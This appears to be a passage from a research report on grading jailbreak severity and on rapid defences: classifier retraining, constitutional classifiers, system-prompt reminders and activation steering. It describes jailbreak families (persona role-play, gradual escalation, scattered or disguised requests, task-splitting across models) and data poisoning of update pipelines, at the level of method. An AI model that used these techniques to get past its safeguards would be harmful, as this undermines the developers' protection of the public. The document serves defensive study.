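CNAS doesn't combine these into a number. It wants the US government to make the assessment and match its response to the risk. The options include patching the model, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with a verified identity, and cutting off public access completely. The government could also help protect the systems that attackers are likely to target, which is useful when nobody can fix the model quickly. CNAS doesn't specify which grades should lead to which response, and Anthropic has set out a response only for its most severe class.

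0DIN already uses a numerical score to sort the submissions to its bug bounty. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives the formula as

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

where each variable runs from 0 to 1. BV is the share of tested vendors whose models are affected, and BM is the share of tested models. RT, or retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the technique works. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the forbidden output. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces output of 80% quality. It scores 6.95 out of 10.

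The score is easy to repeat because software does much of the grading. It checks the model's answers for the details a usable answer needs, and it can distinguish a passing mention of an ingredient from a full procedure. But JEF has no term for publicity or for what the attacker gains over existing tools, so a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would score the same today as in 2021. The formula also gives no extra weight to more dangerous subjects, although 0DIN's tests include nerve agents, anthrax and the text of a Harry Potter novel.

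JEF also puts 40% of the weight on how many vendors and models a technique affects. A jailbreak that works on every subject with perfect output, but only on one model out of ten and one vendor out of five, scores 6.65. That is lower than the score of the technique in 0DIN's example, even if the one affected model is the most capable in the world. This weighting may be acceptable for a bounty programme comparing submissions about many companies' products, but it ranks jailbreaks in the wrong order for a developer deciding whether to restrict its own model.

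A detailed answer is not necessarily dangerous. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) cites earlier cases in which researchers put a lot of work into capabilities that never became practical threats, and argues that measures of technical capability should be combined with operational factors and an analysis of impact. CJS partly does this by including the effort an attack takes, but it requires much more judgement from the rater.

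### One jailbreak on two scales

In a hypothetical case, someone posts a prompt on a public forum that gets a hosted model to write code for many kinds of cyberattack. The code is somewhat better than free tools can produce, though an expert still has to finish it. The prompt usually works on the first try, but it fails if the conversation continues or the model is working as an agent. It also doesn't unlock anything outside cybersecurity.

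| What the developer knows | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| The code is somewhat better than free tools produce | Capability gain: above zero, below the top | Unlocks: intermediate |
| It covers many kinds of attack, all in cybersecurity | Breadth: high | Universality: intermediate |
| It works only in a single exchange | No separate axis | Depth: lowest |
| It works on the first try | Ease of weaponization: high | No separate axis |
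| The exact prompt is public | Discoverability: full score | Diffusion: highest |

On CJS, the jailbreak scores high on everything except capability gain, so its total is likely to be towards the upper end of the scale. The CNAS grades are more mixed. An official might see that the prompt is public but gives limited help in one domain and can't carry out an attack over many steps, and conclude that a patch is enough.

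Now suppose that a second user adapts the prompt so that it also works while the model runs for hours as an agent. On the CNAS axes, depth jumps from the lowest grade to the highest. On CJS, ease of weaponization was already near its maximum, so the score rises mainly if the rater decides that the capability gain is larger too. A careful rater probably would, since an agent that can finish the task removes the need for an expert. But a rater could easily miss this, and an explicit question about depth would prevent that. CJS in turn accounts for how reliably a prompt works, which the CNAS axes leave out. Reliability matters because a published prompt that works once in a thousand tries is much less urgent than one that works every time.

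### Who does the rating

Anthropic wrote CJS and applies it to its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. The card lists the four axes but gives no CJS level for individual findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that Anthropic would say the same thing even if it had found jailbreaks just short of critical. Mowshowitz also worries that requiring a jailbreak to be discoverable as well as universal is too picky.

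The worry about discoverability is serious. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak in the system card is easy to discover, but under the July draft, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability. Testers whom a developer hires before a release normally keep their findings confidential, so no jailbreak they find will match the example, however powerful it is. Anthropic could still use its discretion to raise the level, but outsiders can't tell whether it considered this.

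Ratings of capability gain can depend even more on the developer's own judgment. In June, Anthropic checked the gain from the reported Fable 5 jailbreak by running the same tasks on other models, which is the right kind of test. For the September card, testers at Trajectory Labs obtained working exploits in four sessions by splitting the work into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic wrote that it expected less capable models to produce comparable results unaided, which would make both the capability gain and the CJS level zero. That expectation may well be correct, but the card reports no test of it.

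A developer can also deny that a reported exploit is a jailbreak at all. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic may have been correct, but it was judging a claim against its own product. People who report jailbreaks have raised similar complaints about how companies grade their reports.

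CNAS would give the assessment to two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency. They could test a technique on several companies' models, which is necessary to judge the gain, and they have no product to protect. But officials who would be blamed for a missed attack have a reason to give high ratings. The independent grading body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose might have fewer conflicts of interest, but it does not exist yet. Meanwhile, developers could publish the four scores for each jailbreak, with a sentence explaining each score. This would reveal little about the technique, and others could at least see where they disagree.

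### Whether two raters would agree

Neither Anthropic nor CNAS has reported a test of whether different people give the same jailbreak the same rating. This is a serious gap for scales whose main purpose is to give companies and governments a common language. Since each CJS level is supposed to be several times more serious than the last, even a one-level disagreement is large.

The wording of CJS leaves room for such disagreements. If a jailbreak is so easy to find that it might as well be public, but the only person known to have found it is keeping it confidential, one part of the discoverability rule gives it the full score and another gives it zero. Raters may also disagree about what free tools can do, particularly in the weeks after a new model comes out.

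JEF should do better here because of its fixed formula, but the score still depends on what the tester tries. In 0DIN's worked example, adding a fourth subject on which the technique fails would lower retargetability from two thirds to a half and the score by half a point, if nothing else changed. 0DIN limits this problem with standard tests. It also requires a technique to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, which it considers too prone to breaking content rules.

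Testing CJS would take little work. Anthropic could give twenty written-up jailbreaks, some of them invented, to staff at several companies and at CAISI, have each person score them independently, and publish how often the scores agreed on each axis. If the scorers agreed on breadth but not on capability gain, for example, the next draft could name the tools to measure that gain against.

### Whether publicity should raise the score

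Publicity matters to a response team because a technique that thousands of people have copied needs attention sooner than the same technique in a private report. The objection to including publicity in a severity score is that it doesn't measure how dangerous the technique is in the hands of someone who has it. Publicity can also change overnight. A researcher who feels ignored could raise the score by publishing, and a developer could keep it low by persuading the researcher to stay quiet. If others can easily rediscover a secret technique, a publicity score of zero may understate the risk.

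Anthropic says that capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm, but it adds all four together. Separate ratings for severity and urgency would be more useful, because a single total can make jailbreaks that need different responses look the same. A severe but secret jailbreak needs careful work on a fix, while a moderate one that is spreading fast may need a crude block within the hour.

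Once an exploit is public, discoverability no longer helps rank incidents, because every public technique gets the full score. CNAS makes a finer distinction between publishing a technique and publishing a prompt that anyone can paste in. In the first hours, which of the two is published can significantly affect how many people are able to use the exploit.

Another option is to rate jailbreaks without a total score. SSVC, CISA's replacement for CVSS, uses decision trees, in which the answer to each question determines the next. CISA's *SSVC Calculator* allows different trees for organisations that write patches and those that apply them. A tree for jailbreaks could start with whether the technique gives attackers anything new, then cover whether it is public and whether a quick block is available. The developer and the government could each have their own tree, since only the developer can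 retrain the model. Nobody appears to have tested this for jailbreaks either.

### Biology

Anthropic designed CJS for cyberattacks and doesn't propose it for biology, where several of its assumptions would fail. Most importantly, CJS emphasizes experts, so a jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower for capability gain. That makes some sense in cybersecurity, where novices can already download attack tools, but in biology help for novices is a central concern. A model reaches the lower of Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

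Breadth would also need to change for biological weapons. It matters in cybersecurity partly because an attack takes many steps. Making a biological weapon does too, but someone who can manage every step except one may need only a single answer. A jailbreak that supplied that answer would score very low for breadth, and a rater would have to use discretion to correct for this. The CNAS axes work better because "unlocks" is a separate grade that applies to any subject. However, "universality" still rates a jailbreak as worse if it also works in other domains, which matters little if the biological harm alone would be catastrophic.

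Capability gain is also much harder to measure. A rater can run an exploit on a test machine to see whether it works, but can't safely test instructions for a weapon the same way. 0DIN's software checks whether an answer about anthrax contains the expected details, which doesn't establish that a reader could carry out the work. Anthropic supplements its automated biology tests with expert red-teaming, trials with people and surveys. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's assessments at the higher biological threshold as largely "vibe checks", because the models keep reaching the top scores on the formal tests. Raters who had to score a biology jailbreak within hours would have even less evidence.

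## Experiments on updating classifiers from a few examples

Most experiments on quick fixes involve retraining a safety classifier. The usefulness of a fast update depends on how well the classifier generalises from the few examples available early on and how many harmless requests it starts to block.

### The rapid-response benchmark

The idea goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that developers stop looking for a perfect defence and instead learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a handful of examples. The paper pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. Its results are now of historical interest because the models it protected are long out of date, but most later work starts from its method.

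Their benchmark covers six families of attack: automated rewording, hiding the request inside another task, persuading the model to follow different rules, giving it a large number of examples, escalating gradually over a conversation, and writing the request in code. Each family also has an altered version, which represents attackers adjusting a technique once it stops working. The researchers protected three models (GPT-4o and two small open-weight models) with Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that checks incoming requests. They gave each defence a few successful attacks from every family, then tested it on new attacks with different forbidden requests.

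A classifier trained on one example of an attack may learn the example's subject instead of the technique. Peng and colleagues therefore had a language model write variations of each observed attack aimed at other forbidden requests, with 1,000 attempts per attack family. They compared five ways of using the results.

| Defence | What it does with the examples | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains Llama Guard 2 further on the variants and on harmless requests | Best on original and altered attacks |
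| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Strong on original attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Similarity model | A simple statistical model compares the meaning of prompts | Much weaker on altered attacks |
| Examples on hand | Llama Guard 2 sees the five most similar known attacks next to each request | Lost less on altered attacks, but behind retraining |
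| Added reminder | A language model writes a warning to append to the user's prompt | Gained little from more variants |

After one example from each family, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold (99.6%) on the original attacks and more than 15-fold (93.6%) on the altered ones. Text patterns also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the original attacks after one example. In the first hours after a prompt leaks, a pattern may therefore stop most people who paste it unchanged, and the retrained classifier can be used against those who edit it.

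Without the variants, the retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks, counting original and altered ones together. That fell to about 1.3% with the full 1,000 attempts to generate variants for each family. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less than having them, though the strongest model gave an attack success rate about 40% lower than the weakest. Many variants were useless. For example, one was supposed to ask for a bomb but asked for help building a device to warn the neighbourhood of an emergency. The method evidently works even with many such failures.

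The evidence on harmless requests is weaker. Refusals rose only slightly on WildChat, a public collection of real requests to ChatGPT. But the researchers had adjusted the retrained classifier to match the original's refusal rate on the training data, which included other WildChat requests. They acknowledge that the rise was probably small partly because the classifier had gotten used to WildChat. Refusals could rise much more for a security engineer whose daily work resembles an attack than for the average WildChat user.

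### Classifiers trained from written rules

Peng and colleagues trained an existing classifier to recognize new attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built classifiers from written rules, which makes them easy to rebuild when the rules change. The rules, which they call a constitution, are lists in plain English. One list covers forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and another covers permitted ones, such as school chemistry and common medicines.

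A model without refusal training turns the lists into training data by writing requests that cover all the categories and then answering them. Software discards any refusals. Other programs translate and reword the requests or disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the training data includes the same content in many forms. The developer then trains two classifiers on this material and ordinary harmless text. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. In one test, the block came too late to keep harmful information from getting out in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts.

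This makes retraining quick because nobody has to collect and label real attacks. To forbid a new subject, the developer edits the list and runs the process again. A newly public jailbreak usually disguises a subject that is already forbidden, so the developer would add the technique to the disguises. Sharma and colleagues write that they could adapt quickly when they noticed weaknesses during development, but their experiments measure accuracy and added compute, not how long adapting takes. They also found that more generated data can do harm, and they left automatically generated attacks out of the later version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the forbidden subjects.

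Including the permitted list improved security as well as convenience. Robustness rose by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can run at a stricter setting before it blocks too much. A developer who updates only the forbidden list after an incident loses this benefit.

For the automated tests, the team trained classifiers on chemical weapons and used them to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks included techniques absent from the classifiers' training. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. They also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. The team also tried instructing a general model to act as the classifier. A developer can change such instructions in minutes, but this approach did worse on robustness,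 refusals and cost.

An earlier prototype resisted human attackers well but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. This gives some idea of how much ordinary traffic a developer might block if it responded to an incident by making its classifiers very strict.

The improved version's 0.38 points is an average over all users, most of whom never mention chemistry. On harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% the model refused by itself. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones did not understand the chemistry well enough, but larger classifiers also take more compute on every request.

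### What changed in the 2026 version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text. In the other, the attacker got the model to disguise its answer, so that a classifier that checked only the answer did not flag it. The disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of GPQA questions correctly, but only 49% and 32% under two attacks of this type.

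More examples would probably not have fixed the second weakness. Some disguised answers make no sense without the question, which the classifier checking the answers could not see. Anthropic therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together. A team responding to an incident should check early whether the classifier is missing information it needs, since retraining can't supply it.

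The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, the team put a lightweight classifier in front of it, which passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. They then replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, a very simple calculation on signals the main model already produces while writing. The probe adds almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. The decision on that traffic uses the outputs of both.

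| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Compared with that version, the improvement in refusals is modest, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The saving in compute is much clearer, and it matters for incident response because a developer whose classifiers need little compute can run an old and a new version side by side.

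On about 7,000 stored jailbreak exchanges, the probe missed about 1.4%, nearly as few as a separate small classifier. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The team chose how to weight them using the same stored attacks, which makes the combined result look slightly better than it should, though equal weights did almost as well. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Since it uses the internal signals of one model, a developer running several models would have to train and check a probe for each.

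### Ten thousand harmless requests a day

Percentages this small are easy to misread. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its classifier blocks 99% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless requests. That amounts to 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one blocked request in a hundred is an attack.

An update that raised the catch rate to 99.9% but doubled the false-positive rate to 0.2% would stop less than one extra attack a day and block another 10,000 harmless requests. A developer who watches only the attack success rate could easily call this update a success. Because most blocked requests would be harmless, a single block is also poor grounds for banning an account.

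Blocking a hundred harmless requests to stop one attack may still be worthwhile if the attack is severe enough.

If a technique spreads after publication and attacks rise from 100 a day to 10,000, the same classifier stops 9,900 of them and still blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, so roughly half of its blocks are now correct. Many of those attackers will only be curious, but the higher share of correct blocks is still a reason to accept a stricter classifier during the first days and relax it once interest fades, which requires someone to be responsible for relaxing it.

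Showing that a false-positive rate is low also takes a lot of data. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* harmless requests is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 requests. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 harmless requests, with none wrongly blocked, to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%. To be equally confident about the rate for a specific group, such as chemists, it needs the same number of harmless requests from that group.

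### Releasing an update in stages

A retrained classifier may start blocking input that a customer's software has sent every day for a year. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco, which runs a system of this kind for business customers, releases updates without causing such failures.

Cisco separates fast updates from slow ones. The fast ones are text patterns, written in a format that security teams already use to recognise malware. An analyst writes a pattern for the new attack, and the system runs it against every prompt in its database to see what else it would block. Cisco then releases the pattern to a test environment, and from there to customers a few at a time. Patterns generalise poorly, but their effects are predictable, so Cisco relies on them while it retrains the classifier.

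A retrained classifier takes several days to weeks to release. The team first reviews where its decisions differ from the old version's on a large set of prompts. Next it runs in shadow mode, where it processes live traffic but its decisions have no effect. Customers then move to it gradually. Cisco never modifies a version in service. It installs the new version alongside the old one, so it can roll back by redirecting traffic. Anthropic also ran its 2026 system in shadow mode for a month and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%.

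Labelling errors also make the false-positive rate hard to measure. To measure a rate of 0.1%, the team needs a set of harmless prompts in which far fewer than 0.1% are mislabelled. Otherwise, most of the false positives it counts will be labelling errors. Cisco combines labels from several language models, people and existing patterns, and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers.

Swanda and colleagues describe a procedure but do not measure how many attacks it stopped. A gradual release could not have measured this accurately. With the numbers above, releasing an update to 1% of traffic applies it to 100,000 requests a day. Those requests would produce about 100 false positives, enough to notice a problem the same day, but would include only one attack. To find out whether the update stops attacks, a developer has to test it on stored or newly written attacks.

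### Updating classifiers continually

Several groups have since tested whether classifiers can keep up with attacks over months. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When retrained every week, it missed only 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

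The weekly retraining needed no new human labels. The classifier labelled each week's requests itself, and the next version, trained on those labels, did as well as one trained on human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks people shared in 2023 changed slowly, so each week's classifier could still recognise most of the next week's attacks. It worked less well when the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month. The retrained classifier caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attempts from two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data.

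The fastest update times reported from a live service come from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's automated system updates a small classifier for a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

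Sangfor's system needs at least 30 examples of each threat, and generates about 4,000 training samples from them. Sangfor also focused more on false positives than Peng and colleagues did. One of the new attack techniques was to write requests in classical Chinese. A classifier trained only on attacks in that style might learn to block anything written in classical Chinese, so the system also generates harmless requests in the same style. On an unfamiliar threat, a classifier tends to either block nearly everything or miss nearly everything, so the system then checks which way the current classifier errs and picks training samples to correct that.

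The updated classifier beat others up to five times its size on six new threats, but this was expected because the others had never trained on those threats. The speed of the update is more informative, because it suggests that generating data and retraining can fit into a day and that most of the days or weeks in Cisco's process are spent on checking. However, a developer with hundreds of millions of users has more to check than Sangfor, and the classifiers in these experiments are small.

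Other researchers have tried to avoid most of the training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a small classifier that flags unfamiliar prompts and trains itself on them. It reached its best defence against a new attack after a median of two small updates, though some attacks took up to 38. Afterwards it scored 85% on familiar prompts, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. That is far too low for a service with millions of users. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that picks relevant examples from a database for each request, to show the model how to respond safely. Four examples brought the average attack success rate on three open-weight models below 10%. Many attacks would still succeed, but the developer can add an example without retraining anything, so the method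 might serve as containment while a retrained classifier is being checked.

### Noticing the attack

All of these results assume that the developer already has examples. Peng and colleagues assume that it can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if it could not do so in time to stop the answer. They list quick detection among the conditions their whole approach depends on. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours also seem to exclude the time spent finding and confirming a new threat, since its system starts work only after staff have confirmed one. The staff find new jailbreaks through customers, their own red team, research papers and security forums.

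When an exploit becomes public, the developer at least knows that it exists, and may have a working prompt to generate variants from. But the developer may have only a vague description, and private versions may already be in use. If the 100 daily attacks in the example above were spread evenly over ten techniques, collecting 30 examples of each from live traffic would take three days, even if the developer recognised every attack.

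Piet and colleagues tested a way to find unfamiliar jailbreaks by their effects. When a model gives a harmful answer, their monitor removes the forbidden request from the prompt, substitutes ten others, one at a time, and checks whether the model answers those as well. If it does, the prompt probably contains a universal jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful attempts in the two unfamiliar kinds of attack, while the retrained classifier caught 10% and 14%. By design, the monitor misses narrow jailbreaks. Its false-positive rate was 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms at 10 million requests a day, so a developer could use it to look for new techniques but not to block requests automatically.

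*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that regularly searches for new research papers on jailbreaks and adds the methods it finds to its knowledge base. This could save analysts a lot of reading, but it can't help with a technique that spreads on social media before anyone writes a paper about it.

### Attackers who adapt

The altered attacks in Peng and colleagues' benchmark were fixed in advance and not designed to beat the retrained classifier. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to get around it. Real attackers can keep editing a prompt until it works, then share it. An average success rate of 1% over a fixed set of attacks could mean that every attack works occasionally, or that one in a hundred works every time. In the second case, the fix lasts only until someone finds that attack and posts it.

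Attackers may also target the updating process. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders could corrupt the generated training data, making the updated classifier block chosen harmless requests or let certain jailbreaks through. They write that Anthropic uses rapid response in its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier for more dangerous models. The risk of corrupted data is a reason to keep a person in the process and to test each update on attacks and harmless requests from outside the update pipeline, even if this delays the update by some hours.

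Speed also helps less when a single answer can do great damage. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when an attacker needs many exchanges with the model, or tries a technique on something minor first, because the developer can then block the technique before it does much harm. If one answer is enough, as it may be for a biological weapon, an update the next day comes too late, and the developer has to rely on safeguards already in place before the exploit became public.

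## Experiments on changing the system prompt, internal signals or weights

A developer can change how the model itself responds instead of relying on a classifier to block answers. The developer can add an instruction to the system prompt, alter the model's internal signals while it runs, or train its weights further.

### Adding an instruction to the system prompt

A new instruction in the system prompt takes effect as soon as the developer's servers load it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a safety system for AI agents. Its operators release each new version as a configuration change, separately from server changes, and the paper reports that this separation was essential for updating quickly without accidents. A colleague still reviews each change, which is sensible for system prompt changes too.

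Most tests of this kind of fix use a reminder, a sentence or two telling the model to answer responsibly. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), which reports an early test, found that a reminder cut the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%. Against an automated attack, in which a language model keeps rewording the request, the rate fell only from 72.8% to 67.2%. The human-written jailbreaks of the time had a distinctive style, which probably made them easier for the model to recognise.

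Reminders also make a model refuse more harmless requests. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak defences, tested one on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. With the reminder, nine types of attack succeeded 6.4% of the time on average, and the most successful one 20% of the time. But the model refused 22% of the harmless questions in the XSTest benchmark, up from 8%. These questions sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, so the rise would be much smaller in ordinary traffic. *SoK* also tested Prompt Guard, a small classifier, which blocked every attack but also every harmless XSTest question.

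The effect of a safety instruction can vary a lot by subject. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) told Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to consider safety before answering, then attacked it with conversations that escalated gradually. The attacks' success rate fell from 80% to 8% for malware, but rose from 88% to 97% for a home-made incendiary weapon. A developer who tested the instruction only on malware would have wrongly concluded that it stopped most of these attacks.

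An attacker can still persuade the model to ignore an instruction in the system prompt, because the model processes it as more text. The instruction's effect also weakens as a conversation goes on. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which models stuck less closely to a character set by the system prompt after only a few exchanges. Models that reason at length before answering may recognise a request as harmful early on and then gradually reinterpret it as harmless, according to research cited in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences, including a carefully optimised instruction, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the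 defences.

These tests used general-purpose instructions. In an incident, the developer usually knows something about the technique and could write a narrower instruction that names the subject or the disguise. That should cause fewer false refusals, but an attacker could get around it more easily by changing the disguise. Either way, editing the prompt is a better way to contain an exploit than to fix it permanently.

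### How activation steering works

A language model represents each piece of text it reads or writes as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which its layers update one after another. Some behaviours, including refusal, correspond fairly well to a direction in the space of possible activations, so moving the activations in that direction makes the behaviour more likely. Activation steering does this while the model runs, without changing its weights.

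*AlphaSteer* (2025) describes a simple way to find the direction. The researcher runs the model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, records the activations at one layer, and averages each group. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector:

v = (average for refused prompts) − (average for answered prompts)

While the model runs, the developer's software then replaces the layer's activations h with

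h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 4) for refused prompts and (1, 1) for answered ones. Then v is (0, 3). With α = 0.5, activations of (2, 1) become (2, 2.5), which is closer to what the model produces when it refuses. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model stops making sense.

Steering every request this way makes the model refuse harmless requests as well. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore added a condition:

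h' = h + f·αv

Here f is 1 if the request looks suspect and 0 otherwise. The method sets f using a second vector, c, computed from harmful and harmless prompts. If the similarity between the model's activations and c passes a threshold, the software adds the refusal vector for the rest of the answer. Choosing this threshold involves the same trade-off as choosing a classifier's. A developer can also compute separate conditions for separate subjects and steer only on the subject where a jailbreak works.

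Lee and colleagues built their refusal vector from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with 100 typical openings of refusals or willing answers. They used the main axis of variation between the refusals and the willing answers instead of the plain difference. They tested the method on seven small or mid-sized open-weight models, with 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
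|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Most of the experiments take under an hour to repeat, and extra examples soon stop helping, so a developer would not need to wait for many reports. Steering also restricted a model to a single subject more reliably than a prompt instruction did. But the experiments used plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, which may disguise a request well enough that the condition never triggers. The harmless requests were everyday ones, such as naming two countries that use the euro. Refusing an extra 2.2% of those is a lot compared with the 0.05% of live traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refused.

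### The cost of steering to general ability

O'Brien and colleagues, also in 2024, used a different steering method. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's activations down into "features". Theirs had 24,576 features, only 32 of which were active at once. To find the features behind refusal, they looked at which were active while Phi-3 Mini refused a single typical harmful request, then tested those candidates. They fixed the best one at a high value, 10 or 12, for every request.

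| Phi-3 Mini | No change | Safety instruction | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Escalating attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

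At the higher setting, the model's MMLU score was not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. The model got more benchmark questions wrong without refusing any, and on MMLU it chose answer C far too often. The safety instruction did better against escalating attacks with almost no loss of ability, though on XSTest it produced more false refusals than either steering setting.

The researchers also amplified an unrelated feature for Western philosophy, which could reduce the scores even further. One answer credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing any feature to stay active, whatever it represents. Llama 3.1 8B also lost ability. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that researchers need to understand and address these losses before anyone can use the method in practice, and suggested steering only when a classifier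 is unsure about a request.

### Steering since 2025

More recent methods do less damage to general ability. AlphaSteer learns how strongly to steer each request, under a constraint meant to avoid steering harmless ones. *TERM* (2026) tested it on three small models, which still refused 4.4% to 20.8% of the harmless XSTest questions. With TERM's own method, which also works on activations, the models refused 1.2% to 5.2%.

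Lu and colleagues took another approach, which they call activation capping. They computed activations for 275 characters that a model can play, from consultants to ghosts, and found a direction that separates its normal assistant manner from the rest. Some jailbreaks work by getting the model to play a character with fewer scruples, which moves its activations away from the assistant end. Capping prevents them from moving too far:

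h' = h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie towards the assistant end, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, the formula adds 2v when the measured value is 3, raising it to 5, and adds nothing when the measured value is 7. An ordinary conversation is usually near the assistant end already, so capping interferes with it less than adding a vector every time would.

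Capping activations in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks of this type by nearly 60%. The models did no worse on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional understanding. This trade-off is much better than the one in 2024, and it was achieved on larger models. However, Lu and colleagues picked the best of many settings using the same kinds of tests, and a jailbreak that doesn't involve playing a character may not move the activations along this direction at all.

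*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for incident response because it treats steering as a repair for a specific reported failure. The researchers collected 400 cases in which one of eight open-weight models had given usable harmful help. For each case, they generated 29 related prompts: 19 harmful variants, such as rewordings and translations, five harmless requests with the same structure, and five harmless requests that reused the dangerous words. A good repair makes the model refuse the original prompt and the 19 variants while still answering the other ten. A repair that makes the model refuse everything gets full marks on the harmful prompts and zero on the harmless ones.

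They applied four steering methods, including conditional steering and AlphaSteer, to four of the models. Methods that suppressed the harmful variants well could still make the models refuse far too many of the harmless neighbours, even when MMLU scores barely changed. MMLU can't detect this because its exam questions don't resemble the jailbreak. A developer who checks any fix only against a general benchmark could miss the same problem.

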